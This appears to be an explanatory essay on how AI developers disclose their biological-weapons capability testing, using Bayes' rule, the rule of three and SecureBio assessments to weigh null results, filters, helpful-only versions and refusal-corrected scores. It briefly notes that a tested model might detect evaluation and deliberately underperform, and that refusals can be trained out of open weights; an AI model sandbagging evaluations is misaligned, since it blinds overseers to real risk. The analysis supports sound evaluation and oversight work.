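# Disclosing how AI models were tested when biological risk findings are withheld

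## What does a process disclosure say when a biology finding is withheld?

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. These dangerous capability tests measure what the model can do for a person with harmful aims, whether or not the finished product would agree to do it. The developer publishes its conclusion, or verdict, in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its safety tests and other topics. It keeps most of the tasks and the model's answers private, and sometimes the scores too. Instead, it publishes a process disclosure, which describes which version of the model the testers had, what methods and tools they used, who they were and how long they worked. Outsiders often have little else to help them judge how far to believe the verdict.

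Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports whether the model meets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Both come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rulebook for catastrophic risks. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

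The executive summary supports the second verdict in two sentences. According to the summary, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the tests from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Those weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts. The summary does not name the weaknesses or the tests, or give any biology scores. The verdict is a comparison, so its reliability depends on the earlier verdict about Mythos 5.1.

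Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model in two configurations, with stricter and looser safeguards) is much fuller. It lists the model's failings: weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take expertise to catch. These match the results of the red teaming, open-ended sessions in which people try to get harmful help from a model. Reviewers recorded order-of-magnitude scaling errors and figures that proved to be guesses. Experts also scored the model's uplift, or how much it adds to what a person could do without it, from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

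Anthropic withholds the scenarios, the conversations and the resulting plans. Readers therefore learn that the model made large errors, but not whether an error ruined a plan or took an expert an afternoon to fix. That difference matters a great deal when judging whether the model can replace experts.

Readers also can't assume that the whole account of Mythos 5.1's testing applies to Opus 5.5. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier. The claim "differed only modestly" could therefore rest on fewer tests than Mythos 5.1 went through.

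### Null results and safeguards

A verdict of "not CB-2" rests on null results, meaning tests in which the dangerous capability did not appear. The model may lack the capability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Efforts to bring it out, called elicitation, include careful prompting, giving the model tools, letting it try many times and sometimes training it further.

Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. Some are trained into the model, which learns to refuse certain requests. Others are separate filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block some of them. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tells the two apart in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which repeatedly gave released models the same set of biology prompts. Between October 29 and November 5, 2026, the share of benign and borderline questions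 that Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. SecureBio traced the increase to a change in the filters outside the model.

Someone who tests biology skills through the ordinary product is partly testing its filters, so developers often give testers a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or filters. Anthropic used one for the red teaming of Mythos 5.1 and for its automated CB-1 tests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Whether a null result came from a helpful-only model is one of the most useful facts a process disclosure can include.

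### Why developers withhold content, and how much

Developers usually withhold biology findings to prevent misuse. A good test of weapons knowledge shows which knowledge matters, and a transcript in which the model succeeds is more dangerous. The *Issue Brief* on reporting biology tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that publication can draw attention to a route that a malicious reader had not considered. Developers may also withhold test questions because later models could encounter them in training data and do well from memory. Some material is a trade secret, and the Forum includes custom benchmarks and training data in this category. Readers can seldom tell which of these reasons explains a particular gap, and some justify withholding better than others.

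The smallest gap occurs when the developer withholds only the tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221. These scores bear on CB-1. An outsider can compare them with the stated threshold and with earlier models' scores (Mythos 5 had 0.59 on the image questions), but can't see whether the tasks resemble the hard parts of the real work. Anthropic plans to retire one of its published tests, on the screening of DNA orders, because a good score may be weak evidence that a design would work biologically. Readers could not have known about this problem if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

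A disclosure leaves out more when the developer describes a result in words but withholds the transcripts and detailed scores. One example in the same card is a tabletop exercise that the Frontier Design Group ran with Anthropic. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan the defense of a crop against an imaginary engineered pathogen. The task was beneficial, but it was meant to show whether a generalist with a model can match a top specialist. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. They scored "marginally" higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

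This exercise is some evidence against the verdict that the model cannot replace scarce experts. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group conclude that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario, though specialists remained modestly better at spotting technical problems. How strong the evidence is depends on the size of the gap that remained, and the card reports no scores for the exercise. Scores from only five teams might not settle the question either.

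In the most limited disclosures, a developer confirms that a test took place but withholds the result. In a late 2025 review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained of this habit in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro and found several instances in Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5. He was writing about safety testing in general, not only biology. When governments hold the findings, the public may also learn only that a test took place, because the Forum recommends that details of a specific exploitable weakness go only to those who need them, such as the developer and national security agencies.

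Redaction is a little better, since the reader knows that a passage is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from August, is public in redacted form and has a section on the scope of the redactions.

### Four kinds of process statement

Process disclosures vary a lot in form, but nearly everything in them is about one of four things. The first is the model version and the testers' access to it, which determine whether safeguards could have hidden an ability. The second is the methods and tools, which show how hard the testers tried to elicit that ability. The third is the testers' backgrounds, which affect whether they would have recognized a dangerous answer. The fourth is the time they had, which limited how much testing they could do.

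This form of disclosure goes back to July 26, 2023, when Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), five days after AI companies made safety-testing commitments at the White House. Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who probed its model through a secure interface without the monitoring used on the public product. It called the details of the findings highly sensitive and published only an outline. Models sometimes produced accurate, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas studied but more often in some, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought the models probably had little effect on a bad actor's chances at the time, but expected that they might become a real risk within two or three years.

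Anthropic's result was not null, which makes its reticence easier to understand, but other researchers were left with very little to use. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cites papers by several other groups, but for Anthropic's work it refers to "statements" indicating similar findings. OpenAI's study also withholds some text, with gray bars covering part of a sample answer from a research version of GPT-4. Anthropic was not alone in doing such work in 2023. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum that his firm had been working with developers since February of that year on red teaming, controlled experiments and tests for repeated use.

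Set beside the Mythos 5.1 card, the 2023 post shows how far the form has developed.

| Kind of statement | Anthropic, July 2023 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and access | An unnamed model, without the public product's monitoring | An earlier helpful-only version for most human testing; the final version for automated CB-2 tests |
| Methods and tools | Expert probing; quantitative tests, no scores | Red teaming, uplift trials, a tabletop exercise and automated tests; web search and research tools |
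| Testers | "Top biosecurity experts", no names or number | Internal and external panels; several partner organizations by name |
| Time | More than 150 hours over six months | 16 hours for the tabletop exercise; no hours beside the red-teaming results |

The newer account is more detailed in every row except the last. That is odd, because disclosing hours carries little risk. The Frontier Model Forum's experts did not agree that elicitation methods should be public, and the Forum suggested that developers might safely share the number of hours spent instead. SecureBio reports testers and hours for some of its work, and a reporting standard called STREAM calls for much more.

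A process statement also has to describe the test that produced the withheld finding. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), the launch announcement, names Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the outside organizations that tested the model before release. METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days of access, that it received no payment, and that Anthropic could review and edit a summary before METR signed off on it. But METR was studying whether the model speeds up AI research, so its testing adds nothing to the biology verdict, though a reader who saw only the announcement could easily assume that it does.

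### From "it cannot" to "we can stop it"

Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies argued that their models were not good enough at biology to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, which covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is typical. In a small controlled study, the model gave novices some uplift, but even the best plan from a participant who used it contained critical mistakes that would have made the plan fail in the real world.

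That argument no longer held for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic has since explained that rising test scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give real help to people with basic science training, so it switched on stricter protections as a precaution. Within a few months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities. All four companies now relied on safeguards to keep those abilities from people who might misuse them.

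The evidence a reader needs changed with the argument. If a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability, readers need to know whether the tests would have found that ability. If it argues that its safeguards can stop misuse, they need to know whether those safeguards are strong and switched on, which no capability test can show. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a safeguard failure. According to Anthropic's own Risk Report, the biology classifiers were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and the company downgraded one of its earlier verdicts as a result.

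Anthropic still made claims of inability, but about a higher threshold. By the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the first group of biology tests was meant to rule out the next threshold, and the 2026 cards follow the same pattern. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, in July, the same two verdicts that Opus 5.5 received in September. The verdict on the higher threshold has become less certain, though. For Mythos 5, released between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The August Risk Report also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes, so "no" verdicts from before and after that revision may not mean quite the same thing.

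Outside readers have begun to scrutinize this verdict in particular. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, expand the human-run ones and commission independent risk assessments. According to the review, the newest automated CB-2 test dates from May 2026.

The move to a higher threshold has made it harder to ask developers for openness. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability, partly because there is less to leak from a test that found nothing dangerous. That reasoning works well for a model that is weak in all areas, but badly for Mythos 5.1, because a session that fails to produce a novel weapon may still contain a lot of useful help with a known one.

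The old argument is still the one that matters for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can run such a model on their own machines, where the developer's filters do not operate, and can train the refusals away. The developer cannot take the weights back once people have copied them. Anthropic warned in its 2023 post that bad actors might adapt openly available models if capable enough ones came out. The developer of such a model has no system-level safeguards to fall back on if a null result turns out to be wrong.

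## How much should a null result change a reader's mind?

The chance that a null result is wrong depends on how likely the capability seemed before testing and how often that kind of test detects a capability that is present. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two figures, but system cards seldom give either.

Let p be the reader's probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous capability. The sensitivity, s, is the probability that the test finds the capability if the model has it. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the test points to the capability in a model that lacks it. Testers can get a null result because the model has the capability and they miss it, which happens with probability p(1 − s), or because the model lacks it and they raise no false alarm, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1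 − f). The reader wants to know what share of all null results are misses:

P(capable, given a null) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the capability (p = 0.30), and the test wrongly flags 5% of models that lack it (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability and 700 do not. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses 30 of the 300 and correctly clears 665 of the 700, so 30 of the 695 null results are wrong, or about 4%. A test with a sensitivity of 0.3 misses 210 of the 300, so 210 of the 875 null results are wrong, or 24%. The developer could publish the same verdict after either test, but a null result from the second should lower the reader's estimate only from 30% to 24%.

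The starting probability matters too. The table gives the chance that the model is dangerous after a null result, with f still at 0.05.

| Probability before the test | After a null, s = 0.3 | After a null, s = 0.5 | After a null, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| 30% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 53% | 44% | 14% |

A test that was good enough for a weak model may therefore not be good enough for a strong one. Anthropic calls its judgment about the higher threshold much less clear than before, so readers have reason to start from a lower row of the table. In that row, even a very sensitive test leaves a real chance of error.

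False alarms usually matter less. If the false-alarm rate f rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the 4% becomes 5%. The exception is a method that finds "danger" in almost any model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a procedure that flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones. Despite its excellent sensitivity, a null result would lower a reader's estimated probability of danger only from 30% to 22%.

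Null results in medicine can look alike and differ enormously in value. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018) examined 43 null results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. For each, it computed a Bayes factor, which here is how many times more probable the data are if the treatment has no effect than if it has one. The factors ran from 2.42 to 560.9. A reader who thought an effect was 30% likely should lower that to about 15% after the weakest result and below 0.1% after the strongest. A trial that compared 19 patients with 14 had a Bayes factor of 2.7, and one that compared two groups of more than 5,000 had a Bayes factor of 77.7, though both reported no significant difference.

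Most of the 43 null results were strong evidence, so it would be a mistake to dismiss null results in general. But Hoekstra and colleagues could calculate this only because the trials reported patient counts. When a developer withholds the scores from a biology test, readers have to estimate the test's sensitivity from the description of the testing process.

### Where sensitivity comes from

Testers will find a capability that a model has only if the version they test can show it, their methods draw it out, and someone recognizes it in the answers. Suppose the chances of these are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Each step is likely to succeed, but s, the chance that all three do, is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. A null result then lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the model has the capability from 30% to about 18%.

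Because the chances multiply, sensitivity (s) can't be higher than the lowest of them. Suppose the testers used the ordinary product, and its filters would hide the capability 70% of the time. Sensitivity is then at most 0.3, even with perfect methods and the world's best virologists as testers, and the reader's estimate stays at 24% or higher. More sessions on the same version don't help, because they all run into the same filters. Improving the lowest chance therefore helps most. In the chain above, perfect methods would lower the reader's estimate from 18% to 11%, while a perfect choice of version would lower it only to 17%.

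Statements about the model version and access bear on the first link. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing models whose abilities are not suppressed by safeguards, because anyone who steals or modifies a model can remove the safeguards.

Statements about methods and tools are relevant to the second link, where small details can matter. For example, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the plan for a group of biology evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, says that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score. Evaluators do not always report which setting they used. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, the choice of elicitation affected results more than the choice of model version. It concludes that a claim about a model's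 abilities that does not describe the elicitation is a claim about only one testing setup.

The testers' backgrounds affect whether they notice what they have found. More time gives them more chances to find something and to notice it, though with diminishing returns.

Outside readers already reason this way. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* compares the resources people and the model had in one automated test of RNA sequence design. Human participants could spend two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text, worth about $50, while Anthropic pays specialists in the field the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the resources and suspect that the model could have done better with more, which is a reason to doubt the second link. They also point out that only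 three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, which is a reason to doubt the third.

### Counting attempts

Some developers report a null result as a count, such as no successes in 300 attempts. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. No successes in 300 attempts therefore puts the rate below about 1%. The rule comes from the chance of n failures in a row, which is (1 − q)^n if the success rate is q. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

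Kaur applies this to sets of safety-test prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest of the paper's eight test sets, the limit is 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would still give none in 520 prompts 59% of the time. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would give none 95% of the time. A person with enough access can ask thousands of times, though a novice may not be able to pick out the one good answer.

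The rule works only for independent trials, which red teaming rarely provides. An expert may send a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts that as one trial. If the expert has the wrong idea about how to get an answer, that mistake will probably affect all hundred prompts. A hundred independent failures put the success rate below 3%, but by the exact version of the formula, a single failure only puts it below 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Even if five teams start from scratch, share no information and all fail, that only puts the rate below 45%.

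Automated tests have a milder form of the problem, since testers often write many prompts from one template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar the answers within a template are. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. A disclosure that gives the number of prompts but not how testers produced them can therefore make the effective sample look several times larger than it was.

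A single red-teaming campaign can still be valuable, because its value depends on its sensitivity and very little on how many prompts it used. Kaur calculates that if a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, its failure shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being safe. A fixed set of prompts testing for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much.

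Testers can measure a test campaign's sensitivity with a positive control, by running the same campaign on a model known to have the capability and recording how often they find it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting detection rate. This rate would overestimate the campaign's sensitivity if the model under test, unlike the reference model, detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

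The rule of three also applies only to the conditions of the test. If a product with its filters on refuses all of 100,000 requests, the rule puts a very low upper limit on how often that product will answer similar requests, but the result reveals almost nothing about what the model knows. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for drug trials that report no harmful side effects, but also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

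### Lower bounds and easy tests

A model that succeeds at a task can do at least that much, but a failure is harder to interpret because someone else might get more out of the same model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a certain class of software flaws. Another team then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The first score was correct only as a lower bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers label their results as lower bounds and publish the test conditions, so that others can see what wasn't tried.

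Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse, because testers only have to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. Testers may manage this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a helpful-only model or the ability to train the model further. They lose these advantages once anyone can download the model, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testing meets the standard anyway.

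In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) turn the idea of a lower bound into a mathematical model. They place dangers on a single scale and define the testers' estimate as the highest level that any test detected. If there are no false alarms, that estimate can't exceed the AI model's real level. The chance of missing that the AI model has crossed a threshold depends on the tests between the threshold and its real level. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the testing at level u, the chance of a miss is e raised to the power of minus the total of r(u) over that range.

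In one of their illustrations, which uses invented numbers, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the testing is fairly weak but evenly spread. The chance of missing the crossing is just under 10%. It rises to 40% if testing becomes sparse above level 6, and passes 80% if the threshold also moves up into that sparse region. This suggests that when a developer reports a "no" for a higher threshold than before, a reader needs to know how many of its tests are hard enough to bear on the new threshold, since the easier tests that supported the old verdict contribute nothing to the new one.

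A low score on an easy test can come close to showing that a model lacks a capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices with an undergraduate science background score 60%. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. Testers can therefore use 60% as a "rule-out threshold", below which they conclude that the capability is absent. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the capability, and further tests are needed.

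Bayes' rule explains the asymmetry. Nearly every capable model passes an easy test, so its sensitivity is close to 1. Many incapable models pass it as well, so its false-alarm rate is high. A hard test has the opposite properties. With invented but plausible figures and a starting probability of 30%, the results look like this:

| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
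|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 60% | 2% | 41% |
| Hard | 30% | 1% | 23% | 93% |

A failure on the hardest, most realistic task is only weakly reassuring, though readers might expect it to be the most reassuring result. A failure on the easy test is more reassuring, but only if the model was trying, which again requires a version that does not refuse, and if the questions cover the right skills. In the STREAM example, about 30% of the questions concern a narrow group of techniques that most misuse would not involve, and the imaginary developer names this as its main uncertainty.

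McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state whether they set the threshold before or after running the test, because setting it beforehand promotes impartiality. If the test with a sensitivity of 0.9 produced a high score, the testers might decide that the threshold had been too low and raise it. If there is an even chance that they would, half of the detections become null results, sensitivity drops to 0.45, and the formula puts the reader's probability after a null result at 19% instead of 4%. If they would always raise the threshold, a null result should not change the reader's mind at all. Publishing only the tests that came out null similarly weakens the evidence from a null result.

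Easy tests are less useful now that the leading models pass them. Claude Mythos 5.1 far outscored human experts on the virology questions with images, so a novice baseline cannot rule out much. To rule out CB-2, evaluators would need a task that is clearly easier than replacing a scarce expert and that current models still fail. Without one, the verdict depends mainly on experts' opinions of what the model produced.

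### Using the formula without knowing s

The main objection is that nobody can quantify s for biological weapons. Testers cannot draw a fair sample of tasks because there is no list of every route to a weapon. A positive control needs a model that has the capability, and Anthropic has judged that none of its models meets CB-2. Bova and colleagues, whose mathematical model depends on these sensitivities, concluded that they could not readily infer them from two sets of published evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. On this view, figures such as 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 are guesses that look more precise than they are.

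The objection is right about exact figures, and no reader should conclude from a system card that the risk is 18%. But even rough knowledge of s is useful, because in the formula a higher s always gives a lower probability of danger after a null result, whatever the values of p and f.

A reader who can rank two tests by sensitivity can also rank their null results. If two developers use similar methods and testers, but one tests a helpful-only model and the other a filtered product, the null result from the helpful-only model is stronger evidence. The reader can conclude this without knowing how sensitive either test is. Bova and colleagues likewise think there is much to learn from the relative sensitivity of tests. The method fails when one developer had the better version of the model and the other had the better experts, because the reader has to judge which advantage matters more.

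A reader can also use a range for s. If they think s lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a starting probability of 30% falls to between 24% and 12%. That range is wide, but even 12% is too high to call the danger negligible.

A reader can also work backward from the conclusion to the sensitivity it requires. For a null result to lower the probability of danger from 30% to 5%, the test needs a sensitivity of at least 0.88. If the three links are equally strong, each must be about 0.96. One visible weakness, such as filters left on or a budget that looks too small, is enough to make that implausible. How low the probability has to go depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing a dangerous model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. That regulator should allow release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. If the probability starts at 30%,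 a single test would need a sensitivity of about 0.98 to reach those odds.

One public biology study is an example of a null result reported with its sensitivity. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without safety classifiers. The main result was null, with 5.2% of the AI group completing the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

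The researchers planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Far fewer did, so they recalculated and found that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With those figures as s, and f at 0.05, the formula lowers a reader's belief in a doubling from 30% to only 22%, and in a tripling from 30% to 11%. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect and fairly good evidence against a large one. A further analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a doubling remains possible but anything above 2.6 times is unlikely.

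Even that conclusion applies only to novices doing physical laboratory work with models from mid-2025. About 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more skilled users might have gained more. On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

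In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked experienced forecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology for the probability of a large outbreak of human origin in 2028, before and after the respondents learned the results of the laboratory trial. Most had expected AI to help much more than it did. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, since the trial would probably have missed a doubling and an outbreak depends on much more than a novice's laboratory skills.

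## Which version of the model did the testers have, and for how long?

Testers can find a capability only if the version of the model they receive will show it. A developer can give them the public product with every safeguard running, the same model with its filters off, or a helpful-only version. The developer can also let them train the model further, which anyone can do if the weights are published. Each step removes something that might hide an ability, so with deeper access, failing to find an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

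### From the public product to the open weights

A null result from the public product shows only that the product resisted the testers' requests. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), which introduces a test of how AI agents handle hazardous and routine biotechnology work, found that refusals came most often from the provider's filters, before the agent began reasoning about the task. A tester learns nothing about the model from such a refusal. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, providers also limit how many requests a customer can send, which may leave too few answers for reliable statistics.

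The refusals trained into the model remain when the filters are off. Testers can usually recognize an outright refusal, but a vague answer is harder to interpret. The model may lack the details, or it may have been trained to give only general answers. Testing without filters is most useful for measuring the trained refusals, which matter whenever the filters are off, as they were for 11 months in Anthropic's contractor chats.

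If a helpful-only version attempts every task and still fails, refusal is not the reason. But some developers also try to remove hazardous knowledge through "unlearning", training meant to make a model lose particular information. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testers may wrongly conclude that such a model lacks the knowledge when an attacker could still retrieve it. Testing a helpful-only version would not reveal this, because the model could answer every question and still get the answers wrong.

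Testers with fine-tuning access, who can train the model on their own data, can check whether the lost ability comes back. If a serious attempt fails to restore it, that is some evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and of what customers could do if the developer lets them train the model. It is weaker evidence about kinds of training the testers did not try.

Testers with the weights have every technical means an attacker would have and can examine the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which this kind of access uncovered abilities that questioning alone had missed. But if the developer publishes the weights, attackers also have unlimited time and can use methods invented later. For such a model, a null result from a version that refuses requests is very weak evidence of safety.

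### Three SecureBio assessments

SecureBio tested several OpenAI models before their release in 2026. In three of these assessments, its access clearly affected how much it could conclude.

From April 2 to April 9, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, which are versions saved at different points in training. The filters were off, but the refusals trained into the model were still in place. These refusals hardly affected the results of some tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions, the later checkpoint refused no questions and scored 52.0%, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

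ABLE is a benchmark of nine protein design tasks that could serve beneficial or harmful ends. The model refused so often on most of these tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining runs, in which it did about as well as other leading models. Two of the experts who questioned the model by hand also found that refusals in their own areas of virology made it hard to tell how much the model knew.

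For GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group of organizations in June, the filters were again off, but SecureBio also had a helpful-only version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a sensitive task about evading DNA suppliers' screening of orders. The launch candidate, the version OpenAI expected to release, refused the task, while the helpful-only version of the same checkpoint set a new record on it. Since the filters were off, the refusal must have come from the launch candidate's training. A tester who had only the launch candidate could have reported truthfully that the model never succeeded at the task.

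A model's refusal of one task is also weak evidence that it will refuse others. After the limited release, SecureBio ran its BioTIER prompts on GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

Of the three assessments, the one of GPT-6.2 Astra covered the most versions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), access began on October 26, and SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. The results on a screening task differed sharply between versions:

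| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Filters off, early variant | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |
| Helpful-only | 0% |

The helpful-only version scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored in the same condition. A tester with only the production version would have seen nothing but refusals. The test would have had zero sensitivity on this task, so a reader who had put the chance of the capability at 30% beforehand should have kept that estimate.

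SecureBio would also have missed a fault in the safeguards if it had tested only the production version. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this task even with the filters off, but the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused, so only the filters stopped it from answering. SecureBio found this because it could test the model with the filters off, and OpenAI corrected the fault within a week of the preliminary findings.

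SecureBio's published practices include asking developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without filters or safety training. SecureBio also commits to disclosing which versions it had and for how long, and to saying when its access was insufficient.

### Scores that leave out refusals

When a model refuses part of a test, evaluators can count each refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out. A score that leaves refusals out is called refusal-corrected. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, its raw score is 45% and its refusal-corrected score is 75%.

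The raw score is too low if the model could have answered some of the questions it refused. The corrected score may be too high or too low, because the model tends to refuse the questions that look most hazardous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. These questions are also likely to matter most for a verdict about weapons.

Readers can calculate how much refusals could have changed the model's score. Let r be the share of questions it refused and a its accuracy on the rest. Its score on the whole test would be (1 − r)a if it would have got every refused question wrong, and (1 − r)a + r if it would have got them all right. The true score lies between these two, a range of width r.

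SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's model from May 2025, refused more than 90% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that experts consider especially dangerous. On the questions it answered, it beat GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and refused almost none. If Opus 4 answered a tenth of the questions and got 70% of those right, its score on the full test could be anything from 7% to 97%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have got right. The score on answered questions alone therefore can't show which model would do better on the full test if neither refused.

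A score based on so few answers is also more affected by chance. If a test has 300 questions and the model answers 30, a score of 70% on those 30 has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Running the test ten times does not help much if the model refuses the same questions each time.

Even moderate refusal rates can make a ranking unreliable. On World Class Bio, a test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2% and refused about 16% of the questions, so its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 48% to 64%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%. GPT-5.4's higher published score therefore doesn't establish that it knows more than GPT-5.5.

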